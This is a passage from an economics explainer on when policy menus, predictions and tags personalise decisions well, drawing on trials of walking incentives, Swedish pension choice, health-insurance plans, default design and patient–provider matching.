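A planner can also combine the two methods by offering a different menu to each predicted group. If types and predictions are jointly normal, people with the same prediction have types that follow a bell curve with variance (1 − R²)Var(θ). Two options secure 64% of the gain that remains within such a group, so the total share is

R² + (1 − R²) × 64%.

The best pair lies about 0.8 standard deviations of this narrower curve on either side of the predicted type. The table shows the share of the gain from full personalisation.

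| Variance explained (R²) | Assignment by prediction | Same two options for everyone | Two options fitted to each group | Four options fitted to each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 64% | 67% | 89% |
| 25% | 25% | 64% | 73% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 64% | 82% | 94% |
| 75% | 75% | 64% | 91% | 97% |

Weak predictions add little to a menu. A two-option menu fitted to each person's predicted type does as well as a three-option menu offered to everyone only if the prediction explains at least about 48% of the variance in types. When a third option is easy to add, adding it will often take less work than building such a prediction.

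Fitted menus help only if the limit is on how many options each person can consider. If the limit is on the total number of options, as with the pension fund that could run only n portfolios, predicting a person's type adds nothing.

### What type data is worth once there is a menu

A planner with a menu already in place should pay at most W∞ − Wn per person to learn types exactly. For the pension fund whose members' types are evenly spread from 1 to 10, this is 0.148 percentage points of growth a year with one option, 0.050 with two and 0.014 with four. For a member with €100,000 in savings, knowing their risk aversion exactly is therefore worth about €148 a year if the fund offers one mix, €50 with two and €14 with four.

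Imperfect data is worth less. In the normal case, fitting the menus to a prediction removes a fraction R² of the remaining loss, so the most the planner should pay is

R² × (W∞ − Wn).

A prediction that explains half of the variance in people's types is then worth 50% of the gain from full personalisation to a planner with one option, 18% to a planner with two and 6% to a planner with four. A planner with two options gains nothing by using the prediction only to replace the menu, because assigning each person a decision based on the prediction secures 50% of the gain, while letting people choose from the menu secures 64%.

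These limits apply when the planner's and agents' interests coincide. A seller whose interests conflict with buyers' may pay far more for personal data, because part of its gain comes out of the buyers' surplus. In the earlier example with evenly spread types, half of the gain did. What companies pay for personal data is therefore a poor guide to its value to society.

More data can even make a planner worse off. In the model of *Mechanism Design with Endogenous Principal Learning*, the planner investigates after the agent has reported, and then reports its own findings to the mechanism. Learning everything is optimal in some broad classes of problems, including those with payments and independent private values. In others, the planner does strictly better under a rule that limits what it learns than under any rule that has it learn everything.

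### Tagging and its weakness

George Akerlof introduced the term *tagging* in a 1978 article on welfare programmes and income tax. It means directing support to people with an identifiable trait, such as old age or disability. Suppose a government guarantees a minimum income equal to 40% of the average, needs another 15% of total income for other spending, and raises the money with a flat tax. If it pays everybody the guaranteed amount, the tax rate has to be 55%. If everyone who needs the grant belongs to an identifiable tenth of the population, the government can pay only that group, and a rate of 19% is enough. Tagging allows generous support without high tax rates that discourage work, but any poor people outside the tagged group get nothing.

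The other main weakness is that people may change the observed trait to get a better deal. *Can price discrimination incentivize behavior change?* (Dizon-Ross and Zucker, 2022) cites a study by Frank Wolak of an electricity programme that paid households for using less than their usual amount at peak times. Households responded by using more while the company was measuring their usual amount, which made the later savings easy to achieve.

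Changing a trait doesn't always destroy its value as a tag. If everyone exaggerates by the same amount, the planner can simply subtract it. The damage comes from differences in how much people exaggerate. Suppose a trait would reveal types exactly if nobody had a reason to change it, but everyone wants a larger quantity. The planner raises the quantity by b for each unit of the trait, and people exaggerate in proportion to b, some more than others. If exaggeration varies as much as types do when b = 1, the planner's loss as a fraction of the single-decision loss is

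(1 − b)² + b⁴.

At b = 1, using the tag produces no gain. The best choice is b = 0.59, which achieves 71% of the gain from full personalisation. A planner who keeps refitting the prediction to the latest data reaches b = 0.68 and achieves 68%. This planner responds too strongly to the trait because refitting does not account for how a weaker response would give people less reason to exaggerate.

People who share the planner's aim have no reason to distort a tag, but a menu also works well for them. Tags have the clearest advantage over menus when people's interests conflict with the planner's and the tagged trait predicts their types but is hard to change.

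### A trial of menus and tags

*Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy* (2026), by Rebecca Dizon-Ross and Ariel Zucker, compares the two approaches in a randomised trial that paid people to walk. The researchers recruited 6,882 adults in Coimbatore, in southern India, who had diabetes or high blood pressure or were at high risk of either. Participants first wore a pedometer for six days and walked an average of 7,230 steps a day. They then spent four weeks under one of several arrangements. The table lists the main ones.

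| Group | People | Daily step target | Rupees for each day on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 207 | No paid target | 0 |
| Fixed low | 826 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Fixed medium | 1,274 | 12,000 | 20 |
| Fixed high | 847 | 14,000 | 20 |
| Menu | 970 | Own choice of 10,000, 12,000 or 14,000 | 16, 18 or 20 |
| Tag | 990 | One of the same three, based on steps in the first six days | 20 |

The other 1,768 participants received variants of the menu. Twenty rupees was about $0.29, or 11% of the average daily income per person in participants' households.

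The planner in this trial wants as much extra walking as possible for the money. A target of 10,000 steps gives someone who already walks 11,000 no reason to walk more, and someone who walks 5,000 may not try to reach a target of 14,000. According to J-PAL's *Exercise Incentives to Encourage Adults to Walk More in India*, a summary by a research network that promotes such trials, more than half of the payments in an earlier programme rewarded walking that people were already doing.

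The researchers had to pay more for higher targets because otherwise active people could earn the same money with less effort by choosing the lowest one. The menu offered four rupees more for 14,000 steps than for 10,000. An active person who needs only two rupees to do the extra walking will take the higher target, while a less active person who would need ten will take the lower one. The researchers created this difference by cutting the payment for the low target, much as a profit-maximising seller makes the small option less attractive.

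### How much the menu increased walking

The monitoring group walked 7,192 steps a day, the fixed medium group 7,720 and the menu group 8,140, according to BFI's *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy* (2025), a research brief from the University of Chicago. Compared with monitoring, the medium target therefore added 528 steps and the menu added 948, about 80% more. Average payments were 5.90 rupees a day in the medium group and 6.3 in the menu group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

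The 80% is a ratio of two imprecise estimates. In the 2023 version, Dizon-Ross and Zucker report almost the same estimates, with a standard error of 202 steps for the menu's advantage, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to 810 steps. The monitoring group was small, and the medium target's own effect was not significant even at the 10% level.

The medium target may also be too weak a benchmark. The researchers had named it in advance as their best guess at a single target, but the high target did at least as well. In the 2023 figures, the high target added 706 steps over monitoring and cost less than the menu, which added 947. The menu's effect was only 34% larger than the high target's, and the difference was not significant. A menu's value is its advantage over the best single decision, so the 80% figure probably overstates it.

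A planner who particularly wants less active people to walk more still has a good case for using the menu. The high target had little effect on them, and the menu's effects at the 25th and 50th percentiles of walking were about 2.5 times as large.

The menu seems to have worked by matching people to suitable targets. Among the least active fifth of participants, 80% chose the lowest target, compared with 20% of the most active fifth. Dizon-Ross and Zucker compared the menu with assigning the three targets at random, in the same proportions as people had chosen them. The menu produced 343 more steps a day at slightly lower cost, although the difference in steps fell just short of significance at the 5% level.

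One variant of the menu paid 20 rupees whichever target a person chose. A third of people still chose the medium or high target, perhaps out of pride or to commit themselves to walking more. The 2022 version of the study, which had fewer participants, described the wish for commitment as key to the menu's success, while later versions put more weight on the differences in pay. With equal pay, more of the active participants chose the low target, and the group assigned the targets it chose from this menu walked only 98 steps more than the fixed medium group. However, the difference between the two menu groups was not significant, so the evidence that unequal pay was essential is only suggestive.

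### How the tags compared

The researchers tested additional tags without recruiting more people. They trained an algorithm on the fixed groups to predict which target would produce the most walking for each kind of person. They then looked at people whose randomly assigned target matched the algorithm's pick for them.

A tag based on data that health authorities could easily obtain, such as age, sex and weight, did no better than giving everyone the medium target, because these traits predicted too little about how much people walk. A tag based on all the data from the start of the trial, including measured steps, did about as well as the menu. The newest version of the study still reports this near-tie, and Dizon-Ross and Zucker point out that the menu needs much less data and gives people no reason to manipulate it.

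The group whose targets were based on measured steps also walked about as much as the menu group. People in this group knew in advance that walking less in the first six days could get them an easier target for the same pay, but on average they walked slightly more, if anything. This is encouraging for tags, but it might not last in a permanent programme, where people would have time to learn to game the rules. J-PAL also considers this method less cost-effective at scale, because someone has to keep collecting the data.

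The two methods tied, but people's menu choices contained information that the step data did not. Everyone in the monitoring group had picked a target from the menu before learning their group. Those who had picked higher targets later walked more than others with the same measured steps, although nobody paid them to. Fitting a different menu to each activity level might therefore beat both methods, but the trial did not test this.

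The trial measured exercise rather than welfare, since step counts leave out the effort of walking and the value of the payments to participants. Someone who would walk 12,000 steps a day anyway loses up to two rupees a day when the menu replaces the fixed medium target. J-PAL reports that, among 1,520 participants, each additional 1,000 daily steps lowered blood sugar by 7.23 milligrams per decilitre. At that rate, the menu's 420 extra steps would lower it by about 3 milligrams per decilitre. Blood pressure and body mass index did not change. The estimated health benefits of 1.3 rupees per 100 steps exceed the estimated costs of between 0.11 and 1.01 rupees, but four weeks is too short to show whether the extra walking lasts.

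### Deciding who gets to choose

Electricity programmes offer evidence closer to welfare, because economists can estimate the cost of producing power at different times. In *Selection on Welfare Gains* (Ito, Ida and Tanaka, 2021), households received randomly assigned incentives to switch to a plan whose prices follow that cost. Households that respond more strongly to prices, and so generate larger welfare gains, were more likely to switch. Self-selection therefore helped the planner, although households chose for their own benefit.

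Letting people choose doesn't help with every group. Ida, Ishihara and colleagues (2022), in *Choosing Who Chooses*, worked with Japan's environment ministry on a programme that paid households to save electricity at peak times, when power costs much more to produce than households pay for it. Each enrolled household adds to the cost of running the programme, so a household that joins for the money but saves little electricity reduces welfare. The researchers randomly divided households into three groups. They enrolled everyone in the first and nobody in the second, and let households in the third decide.

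With these three groups, researchers can work out whose choices are useful. Take households with similar observed traits, and let u be average welfare when nobody joins, s when they choose, and t when everyone joins. If a share k joins when given the choice, and having a choice does not itself change how households behave, then

- s − u = k × (average effect of the programme on those who would join), and
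- t − s = (1 − k) × (average effect on those who would decline).

Letting households choose is best if the first effect is positive and the second is negative. The next table shows three invented groups in which half of the households would join.

| Group | Nobody joins | Households choose | Everyone joins | Effect on joiners | Effect on decliners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 1 | +8 | −6 |
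| B | 0 | 2 | 5 | +4 | +6 |
| C | 0 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −2 |

The planner should let group A choose, enrol all of group B and exclude group C. In group B, the households that decline would have raised welfare even more than those that join, perhaps because they underestimate how much they could save. In group C, the households that join reduce welfare most.

Ida and colleagues used an algorithm to find the best such rule for the Japanese households. It excludes 24% of them, enrols 31% and lets 45% choose. Its welfare gain is 42% larger than that of the best rule based on observed data alone. Among the 45%, the programme had a large positive effect on households that would join and a negative effect on those that would decline. Giving the other households a choice would have lowered welfare. Combining data with choice also did better under welfare measures that Ida and colleagues designed to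 balance equality against efficiency.

The 42% figure comes from comparing two practical rules and does not measure how close either comes to full personalisation. Whether the planner can enrol people without asking also matters. Doing so is fairly harmless when the programme can only pay households, but a hospital could not treat 31% of its patients without their consent. A planner who must let people decline can still use the data to decide whom to invite.

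In a programme that runs for several periods, the planner can also learn from what people did earlier. In *Dynamic Targeting*, Ida, Ishihara and colleagues find that rules that account for repeated participation can beat a single assignment, partly because people learn and form habits. Earlier choices can improve predictions, so a planner who starts with a menu may need to buy less data later.

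## When people choose badly from the menu

People who choose from a menu do not always know their own types. Suppose an agent of type θ acts as if their type were θ + e, where the error e averages zero and is unrelated to θ. If the menu contains every possible quantity, the agent takes q = θ + e, and the average loss in the quadratic model is

½E[(θ − q)²] = ½Var(e).

Giving everyone the same decision loses ½Var(θ), and assigning decisions by prediction loses ½(1 − R²)Var(θ). Free choice is therefore better than a single decision only if the variance of errors is less than Var(θ), and better than a prediction only if it is less than the variance in types that the prediction doesn't explain. For example, if the variance of errors is 60% of Var(θ), free choice is better than a single decision but worse than a prediction that explains half the variance in types.

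### When extra options do harm

A short menu gives some protection against mistakes, because people who slightly misjudge their type usually still pick the right option. Only those near the boundary between two options get it wrong, and they are almost indifferent. With evenly spread types and n evenly spaced options, someone who is a distance x from the boundary and picks the wrong side loses an extra x/n. Each of the n − 1 boundaries then adds Var(e)/(2n) to the average loss, which comes to

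1/(24n²) + ½(1 − 1/n)Var(e).

This is exact if no error exceeds 1/n, and it overstates the loss otherwise. Comparing it with ½Var(e) shows that n options beat unlimited choice whenever Var(e) is more than Var(θ)/n. Four options are therefore better than unlimited choice if the variance of errors is more than a quarter of the variance of types.

The next table gives an example with large errors. Half of the agents overestimate their type by ¼ and the other half underestimate it by ¼, so the variance of the errors is three quarters of the variance of types.

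| Menu | Share of the gain without errors | Share of the gain with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 75% | 38% |
| Three options | 89% | 39% |
| Every quantity from 0 to 1 | 100% | 38% |
| Any quantity at all | 100% | 25% |

Quantities below 0 or above 1 are wrong for everybody, and agents choose them only by mistake. Removing them gives nearly all the benefit of a short menu. The other extra options do little harm here, but would do more if errors were even larger.

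Long menus do more harm if they make people choose less carefully. If the variance of errors is v times the number of options, the loss from mistakes is ½v(n − 1). This has the same effect as a fixed loss of v/2 per option, so the earlier cube-root rule gives the best menu length.

### Hundreds of pension funds in Sweden

In 2000 Sweden began letting workers choose how to invest part of their public pension, worth 2.5% of their pay. They could pick up to five of 456 funds or leave the money in a default fund, and a campaign urged them to choose for themselves. By January 2018 there were 846 funds.

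Cronqvist and Thaler (2004), in *Design Choices in Privatized Social-Security Systems*, compared the default portfolio with the average portfolio of savers who chose their own. The choosers held 96% in shares, compared with 82% in the default, and 48% in Swedish shares, compared with 17%. They lost about 40% in the first three years, while the default lost 30%. Those years included the collapse of technology shares, so the losses are weak evidence of how well people chose. Fees are better evidence because savers could see them in advance. Choosers paid 0.77% a year, compared with 0.17% for the default.

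The gap in fees later narrowed. *Individual Investor Activity and Performance* (Dahlquist, Martinez and Söderlind, 2011) reports that total fees in 2010 averaged 0.53% for choosers and 0.31% for savers in the default. Even this difference of 0.22 percentage points is more than the 0.15 points that full personalisation was worth in the earlier example of a pension fund with types from 1 to 10. A saver who leaves the default to get a more suitable level of risk can easily lose more in fees than the better fit is worth.

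Savers rarely corrected their choices. Dahlquist and colleagues found that 30% of those who managed their own accounts stayed in the default from 2000 to 2010, and another 39% chose once and never changed funds. Those who chose once earned 1.7% a year, while people who changed funds earned between 2.5% and 8.6%, depending on how often they changed. Most of the difference came from the changes themselves, so some savers did choose well. But only 1.5% of savers made more than 20 changes. In *When Nudges Are Forever* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018), Henrik Cronqvist, Richard Thaler and Frank Yu summarise later data on 7.3 million savers, which show that the effects of the original design lasted nearly two decades.

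The Swedish menu also contained funds that were bad for everyone. Kinnerud and Lorentzon (2022), in *Dominated pension investments*, identified two index funds that charged 0.20 and 0.25 percentage points more than a third fund with the same expected holdings. They sent letters to 18,000 savers in the two expensive funds. A letter that pointed out the problem and named the cheaper fund raised the share who switched to it within three months by 3.1 percentage points.

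The effect was small partly because only about 11% of recipients read the letters. But Kinnerud and Lorentzon estimate that even among readers, lack of awareness and the effort of searching explain at most 45% of these choices. More than half of the readers kept the expensive fund after learning the name of the cheaper one.

### Health plans that cost more whatever happens

*Do Individuals Make Sensible Health Insurance Decisions?* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2015) studies employees of a large American firm who could choose their deductible, the amount they pay for care before insurance begins to cover their costs. Many of the plans were *dominated*, meaning that another plan was cheaper however much care the employee needed. For example, a plan that charged $600 more in premiums to lower the deductible by $500 would be dominated.

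A majority of employees chose dominated plans. In the version published in 2017, their excess spending came to 24% of their plan premiums. Most employees would have been better off if the firm had enrolled everyone in the single plan with the lowest expected cost, so the menu did worse than a single decision. Bhargava and colleagues attribute the choices mainly to a poor understanding of insurance. The length of the menu was not the main cause, since people made similar mistakes in experiments with much shorter menus.

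Dominated plans are common. *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans* (Liu and Sydnor, 2022) studies employers that offer both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan. At roughly half of them, the high-deductible plan is financially better across a wide range of medical needs, typically by more than $500 a year. Employers can create this gap without intending to mislead, by passing on to employees the difference in average cost between the two plans.

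In *Improving the Quality of Choices in Health Insurance Markets* (2016), Jason Abaluck and Jonathan Gruber tested whether smaller menus help, using data on school employees in Oregon, where districts offered different numbers of health plans. They found that the typical employee could have saved more than $600 by choosing a different plan. Employees with fewer plans to choose from did better because the additional plans on longer menus were worse on average and employees failed to avoid them, not because employees chose more skilfully from short menus. Software that recommended plans made little difference because many employees avoided its recommendations.

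In these studies, the main danger of a long menu is that it contains more bad options. There is less evidence that length itself makes people choose worse.

### Two trials in which choice lowered performance

A menu can also disappoint the planner when people choose sensibly. In *Gain-Loss Incentives and Physical Activity*, Adjerid, Loewenstein and colleagues (2022) gave students with Fitbit step counters a one-week target 20% above their usual number of steps. One scheme paid $1 for each day a student met the target. The other paid $1.25 for each day on target but took away $1 for each day the student missed it. The researchers assigned some students to a scheme at random and let 100 others choose. Of those 100, 77 chose the scheme without penalties.

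Students assigned to the scheme with penalties walked about 2,000 more steps a day, and the benefits lasted for six months after the payments ended. Students who could choose their scheme had only a small, brief increase, because those who would have gained most from penalties tended to reject them.

Rejecting the penalties may not have been a mistake. The scheme with penalties pays more only to students who meet the target on more than 80% of days. The researchers wanted more steps, while students may have preferred safer earnings, so the rejection looks more like the conflict of interest in delegation than an error. The groups were also small, with only 55 students assigned to the penalties.

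The second trial is harder to explain. In *Should Individuals Choose Their Own Incentives?*, Woerner, Romagnoli and colleagues (2021) recruited 499 students in Amsterdam for a 36-day programme of short meditation sessions. A constant scheme paid €2 per session, and a streak scheme paid €8 for every three consecutive days. The streak scheme suits people who expect to meditate regularly.

| Group | Students | Average sessions completed |
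|---|---|---|
| No payment | 165 | 11.50 |
| Scheme assigned at random | 163 | 22.72 |
| Own choice of scheme | 171 | 18.75 |

Poor matching of students to schemes can't explain the four-session difference. The researchers randomly assigned the two schemes in almost the same proportions as students chose them, so even students who chose blindly should have completed about as many sessions as the random group. In fact, students who expected more benefit from meditation were more likely to choose streaks, as they should have been.

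Woerner and colleagues infer that choosing itself discouraged people. Students who picked the constant scheme averaged only 13 sessions, perhaps because they took picking the easier scheme as a sign that they wouldn't meditate much. The effect appeared only among the 80% who did not already meditate. Experience might therefore explain why a menu increased walking in Dizon-Ross and Zucker's trial but reduced meditation here. However, the researchers had not included the explanation in their preregistered plan, and they measured sessions rather than welfare. Of the students who had a choice, 86% said they would want to choose again.

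### Mistakes or unseen tastes

A planner who calls a choice a mistake assumes they know what is good for the person choosing. Economists disagree about how often this assumption is justified. In an earlier study, Abaluck and Gruber concluded that many older Americans chose the wrong drug insurance. Jonathan Ketcham, Nicolai Kuminoff and Christopher Powers objected that the apparent mistakes could reflect plan features that Abaluck and Gruber's model left out.

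The choice-error model shows how much depends on this. Suppose a fraction λ of the variance in apparent errors is really taste that the planner can't see. Free choice then loses only ½(1 − λ)Var(e), while a single decision loses ½(Var(θ) + λVar(e)), because it ignores the unseen tastes as well. Free choice is better if

(1 − 2λ)Var(e) < Var(θ).

If at least half of the apparent error in people's choices is actually taste, letting them choose is better than imposing a single decision on everyone, however erratic the choices look. A planner who judges people's choices against a formula should therefore hesitate before overriding them.

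Dominated options are the best evidence against this defence, since it is hard to name a taste they satisfy. Some employees may want a low deductible to avoid large, unexpected bills, but Bhargava and colleagues found in experiments that this was not the main reason for choosing one. In Sweden, all the funds were on the same platform and switching was free. One of the expensive index funds advertised its active role in shareholder meetings, but its savers responded to the letters at least as strongly as savers in the other fund. They should have been less willing to leave if they had chosen the fund for that role.

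### Pruning the menu

A planner can safely remove dominated options, because nobody who chooses well would take them. Removing other options hurts the people they suit. In the example with large errors, replacing a menu of every sensible quantity with the best short menu raised the share of the gain only from 38% to 39%.

*Refining the choice architecture in the Swedish Premium Pension* (Barr and Diamond, 2020) proposes a menu that combines a default with a few state-run funds, index funds that the state selects by tender, and a marketplace of other selected funds sorted by category. Sweden has since reduced the number of funds, according to the trade magazine portfolio institutional. Removing funds helps only if whoever selects the funds can recognise the bad ones, and it does not help savers who choose the wrong level of risk from a list of good funds.

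### Defaults and required choices

A default with the right to opt out gives a single decision to people who do nothing and a menu to everyone else. A planner can instead require everyone to choose. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi, Laibson, Madrian and Metrick, 2009) compares the two policies for people who tend to procrastinate.

In a simplified version of the model, the effort of choosing changes each period and is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Someone who waits loses L per period, where L rises with the square of the distance between the default and the person's ideal. People count future losses at a fraction β of their true size.

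1. Let V be the expected total loss from waiting, including this period's L. A person opts out when the effort costs less than c = βV.
2. A person who waits loses L now. Next period they opt out with probability c, at an average cost of c/2, and otherwise wait again. So V = L + c²/2 + (1 − c)V.
3. Substituting V = c/β gives c = √(2βL/(2 − β)). The expected cost of having the default, before the person knows how much effort choosing will take, is V − L.

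Requiring a choice immediately costs 0.50 on average. The table shows the expected cost of a default instead.

| Loss per period from the default (L) | No procrastination (β = 1) | Procrastination (β = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

People who don't procrastinate never lose from having a default, since they wait only when waiting is worthwhile. Procrastinators do worst under a default that is moderately wrong for them. They would switch away from a very bad default at once, but a moderately bad one never seems urgent enough to change, so the losses add up over time.

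A compromise default can therefore be a poor choice. Suppose workers form two equal groups with β = ½, and a default halfway between their ideals costs everyone 0.50 per period. The expected cost is 0.65 each. If the planner instead sets the default at one group's ideal, that group loses nothing. The other group is twice as far from the default and would lose 2 per period, so its members opt out immediately at a cost of 0.50, and the average cost across both groups falls to 0.25.

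Requiring a choice is best when people procrastinate badly and their needs vary widely. With evenly spread types and a default in the middle, requiring a choice never beats the default if β is ½ or more. If β is ⅓, it beats the default once the people at the ends of the range would lose more than about 0.49 per period. Carroll and colleagues also studied a company that required new employees to decide whether to join its savings plan. Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own. Within three months, savings rates reached a pattern that would otherwise have taken 30.

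The calculation assumes that people who choose will pick their ideal option. If they instead act on θ + e, where e is their error, requiring them to choose also exposes them to that error. The requirement can get people to act sooner, but it doesn't help them learn their type. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues find that poor financial knowledge favours a default.

Defaults have the opposite weakness, since they may not suit the people who rely on them most. Böhnke, Brüggen and Post's *Well-Appreciated but (Too) Difficult Pensions Choices?* reports a survey of 2,646 Swedish savers. Those who disliked risk or knew little about the system tended to be in the default fund, which is one of the riskiest available. Slides by Choi show that it invests the equivalent of 125% of savings in shares until age 55, then reduces this to 42% by age 75. The fund uses age as a tag but makes no allowance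 for differences in risk tolerance between people of the same age.

Kinnerud and Lorentzon suggest requiring savers to periodically reconfirm any choice other than the default. If savers who did not respond went back to the default, this would correct some old mistakes, but it would also move people who had chosen well and missed the reminder.

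## When one person's choice affects others

A larger menu can lower welfare even when nobody makes a mistake. One person's choice may use up a place that someone else needed more, or add to a bill that everyone shares. Most of the earlier models avoided both problems by assuming that one agent's decision leaves no other agent worse off.

Suppose two doctors, A and B, can each take one more patient. Patient 1 values A at 1.0 and B at 0.9, while patient 2 values A at 0.9 and B at 0. The best assignment sends patient 1 to B and patient 2 to A, for a total of 1.8. Free choice produces this assignment if patient 2 chooses first. If patient 1 chooses first, patient 1 takes A to gain an extra 0.1, which leaves patient 2 with B and lowers the total to 1.0. If the order is random, the total under free choice averages 1.4.

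Removing A from patient 1's menu raises the average to 1.8. Patient 1 loses 0.05 on average and patient 2 gains 0.45.

### Menu loss and coordination loss

Raman and Wiberg (2026) study this problem in *Matching with Choice*, for health systems that must find new doctors for patients whose doctor has left. The system sends each patient a fixed list of providers. Patients respond in random order, and each either takes their favourite listed provider that still has places or declines them all. Nobody gains by waiting, because options can only disappear.

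They compare the outcome with the best assignment under full knowledge of patients' values, and split the shortfall into two parts:

- *Menu loss* is what would still be missing if the planner could assign patients to the listed providers in the best possible way.
- *Coordination loss* is the further shortfall that arises because patients choose one after another without considering each other's needs.

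The table applies this to the two doctors.

| Patient 1's menu | Patient 2's menu | Menu loss | Coordination loss | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and B | 0 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| A | A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| B | A | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |

Adding options never increases menu loss, but it can increase coordination loss. There is no coordination loss when places are unlimited, as they were for the pension fund.

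### What a planner can guarantee

The planner in this example knew the patients' values. In Raman and Wiberg's model, values lie between 0 and 1, and the planner has only estimates of them, each of which may be wrong by up to ε. Patients know which provider they prefer, so letting them choose uses information the planner lacks.

Finding the best menus is NP-hard, even with two providers who have one place each and menus of one option. Suppose three patients would refuse either provider with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The planner may offer the same provider to several patients, and the probability that the provider's place stays empty is the product of their refusal probabilities. The planner does best when the two providers' products are equal, so it should offer one provider to the third patient and the other to the first two. With many patients, this means splitting a long list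 of numbers into two groups with equal products, which is a known NP-hard problem.

A simple alternative is to treat the estimates as correct, compute the best assignment, and offer each patient at most one provider. This policy has no coordination loss, and its average total loss is at most 2ε per available place.

1. The estimate of what a patient gains from a provider, compared with staying unmatched, is wrong by at most 2ε. The full-information assignment is therefore worth at most 2ε per place more than its estimated value.
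2. The planner's assignment has the highest estimated value of all, so it looks at least as good as the full-information one.
3. Errors average zero and patients can decline, so on average the planner's assignment is worth at least its estimated value.

Raman and Wiberg prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee much better. In their example, each provider has twice as many interested patients as places, and these patients want no other provider. They look the same to the planner, but half value a place at ½ + ε and half at ½ − ε. With full information, the planner would fill nearly all the places with the patients who value them more. Any menu based on the estimates fills the places with a random mix of both groups and loses about ε of welfare per place. Longer menus don't help, because every patient takes a place if one is left.

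Offering every provider to every patient has no comparable guarantee. Suppose there are 100 patients and 100 providers, and each provider has one place. One patient values one provider at 1. All the other patients value that provider at almost nothing, but still slightly prefer it to the rest. Everyone tries to get this provider, so the patient who values it highly succeeds only one time in 100. Free choice achieves about 1% of the possible welfare, even if the planner's estimates are perfect.

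These are worst cases, and single offers are often not the best policy. If a planner has the same estimate for two free providers, and their true values are spread evenly within ε of it, a patient who picks the better one gains ε/3 on average over a single offer.

### Deciding which options to show

Extra options are most useful when nobody else needs them much. Raman and Wiberg measure this need with *shadow prices*, which reflect how much a place with each provider adds to the best possible total. In the opening example, a second place with A would raise the total by 0.1, while losing A's only place would lower it by 0.9. If A's price is between these two figures and B's is zero, patient 1 prefers B and patient 2 still wants A.

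The total gain from any assignment equals what patients gain after subtracting the prices of their places, plus the sum of those prices. The first part is largest when every patient has their favourite option at these prices, and the second when every place with a positive price is full. An assignment that meets both conditions is therefore the best one.

If a health system could charge these prices, patients would choose the best assignment themselves, provided ties were broken correctly. Since it usually can't, Raman and Wiberg use the prices to design menus. Their algorithm generates many plausible sets of true values, computes the shadow prices for each set and averages them. For each patient, it ranks providers by how far their value exceeds the price on average. It offers the highest-ranked ones, up to a limit, and leaves out any whose value never exceeds the price.

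In one example, three providers have one place each. The planner estimates that patient 1 values each provider at ½ and that patient 2 values them at ¾, ¼ and ¼. If the errors in these estimates are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, offering each patient a single provider yields an average total value of 1.25, and free choice yields 1.21. The algorithm reserves the first provider for patient 2, lets patient 1 choose between the other two, and yields 1.28.

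Without the third provider, single offers still yield 1.25. The algorithm now shows both patients both providers, and the average falls to 1.14. It does worse because it checks whether a provider is worth its price to a patient, but not whether the patient has a nearly equal alternative. In the opening example with menus of two, it would also show patient 1 both doctors, and the average would be only 1.4.

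### When choice helps in simulations

Raman and Wiberg tested the algorithm on 1,225 simulated patients and 700 providers in Connecticut. Each provider had one place on average, and each menu listed up to 25 providers. They took providers' locations and specialties from Medicare data and generated patients' preferences from distance and medical needs.

When estimates were wrong by at most 0.01, the algorithm's menus and single offers performed almost equally well. The menus raised total welfare by 11% with errors of up to 0.25, and by 19% with errors of up to 0.5. An error of 0.5 is half the scale, so the planner in the last case knows very little. Because the preferences came from a formula, these figures are not predictions of what a real health system would gain.

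Taking account of other patients' needs matters most when places are scarce. With an average of five places per provider, the algorithm's menus were at least 17% better than single offers, but so were lists of the 25 providers with the highest estimated value for each patient.

Very short menus did badly. With errors of up to 0.25, the algorithm needed to offer about five options to beat single assignment, and with errors of up to 0.05 it needed about ten. In the earlier models without scarcity, a second option often gave most of the gain, but here the few providers on a short menu may all be full by the time a patient responds.

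Choice adds nothing if the planner's estimates are exact, because single offers already achieve the full-information benchmark. Nor does it help if the errors are too small to change which provider a patient prefers, or if the patient values all available providers equally. Choice can do harm when patients agree on which providers are best. In simulations where providers differed mainly in a quality that every patient valued, single offers did best.

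### Rankings and personalised recommendations

How far people agree also determines what kind of information helps them choose. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025), in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, consider n agents who choose in turn among n items. Agent x values item y at

u = (1 − ρ)q + ρφ,

where q is the item's quality, which is the same for everyone, and φ is how well the item fits this particular agent. A higher ρ means that tastes differ more. Quality and fit follow independent bell curves with standard deviations σ_q and σ_φ. A public ranking tells agents the quality of each item, and personalised recommendations also tell them the fit. Without either, agents choose blindly.

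If any number of agents can have the same item, as with films on a streaming service, a ranking lets everyone take the best one. The best of n draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, so a ranking raises average welfare by about

(1 − ρ)σ_q √(2 ln n).

Personalised recommendations let each agent pick the item with the highest combined value, for a total gain of about

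√((1 − ρ)²σ_q² + ρ²σ_φ²) × √(2 ln n).

If each item can go to only one agent, a ranking adds exactly zero. Some agents get better items, but others get the ones left over, and the average quality across all items is fixed. Fit is different because two agents can each get the item that suits them better. Personalised recommendations therefore still raise average welfare, by about

ρσ_φ √(2 ln n).

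The table shows these gains when quality and fit vary equally, in multiples of σ√(2 ln n), where σ is their common standard deviation.

| ρ | Unlimited supply: ranking | Unlimited supply: added by recommendations | One of each item: ranking | One of each item: added by recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.80 |

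With unlimited supply and fairly similar tastes (ρ = 0.2), a ranking secures 97% of the possible gain, so there is little reason to learn individual tastes. With limited supply, recommendations are the only source of gain. Recommendations that explain half of the variance in fit secure about 71% of the gain from perfect ones.

The formulas are approximations for large markets. With 1,000 items, √(2 ln n) is 3.7, while the best item is on average only 3.2 standard deviations above the mean.

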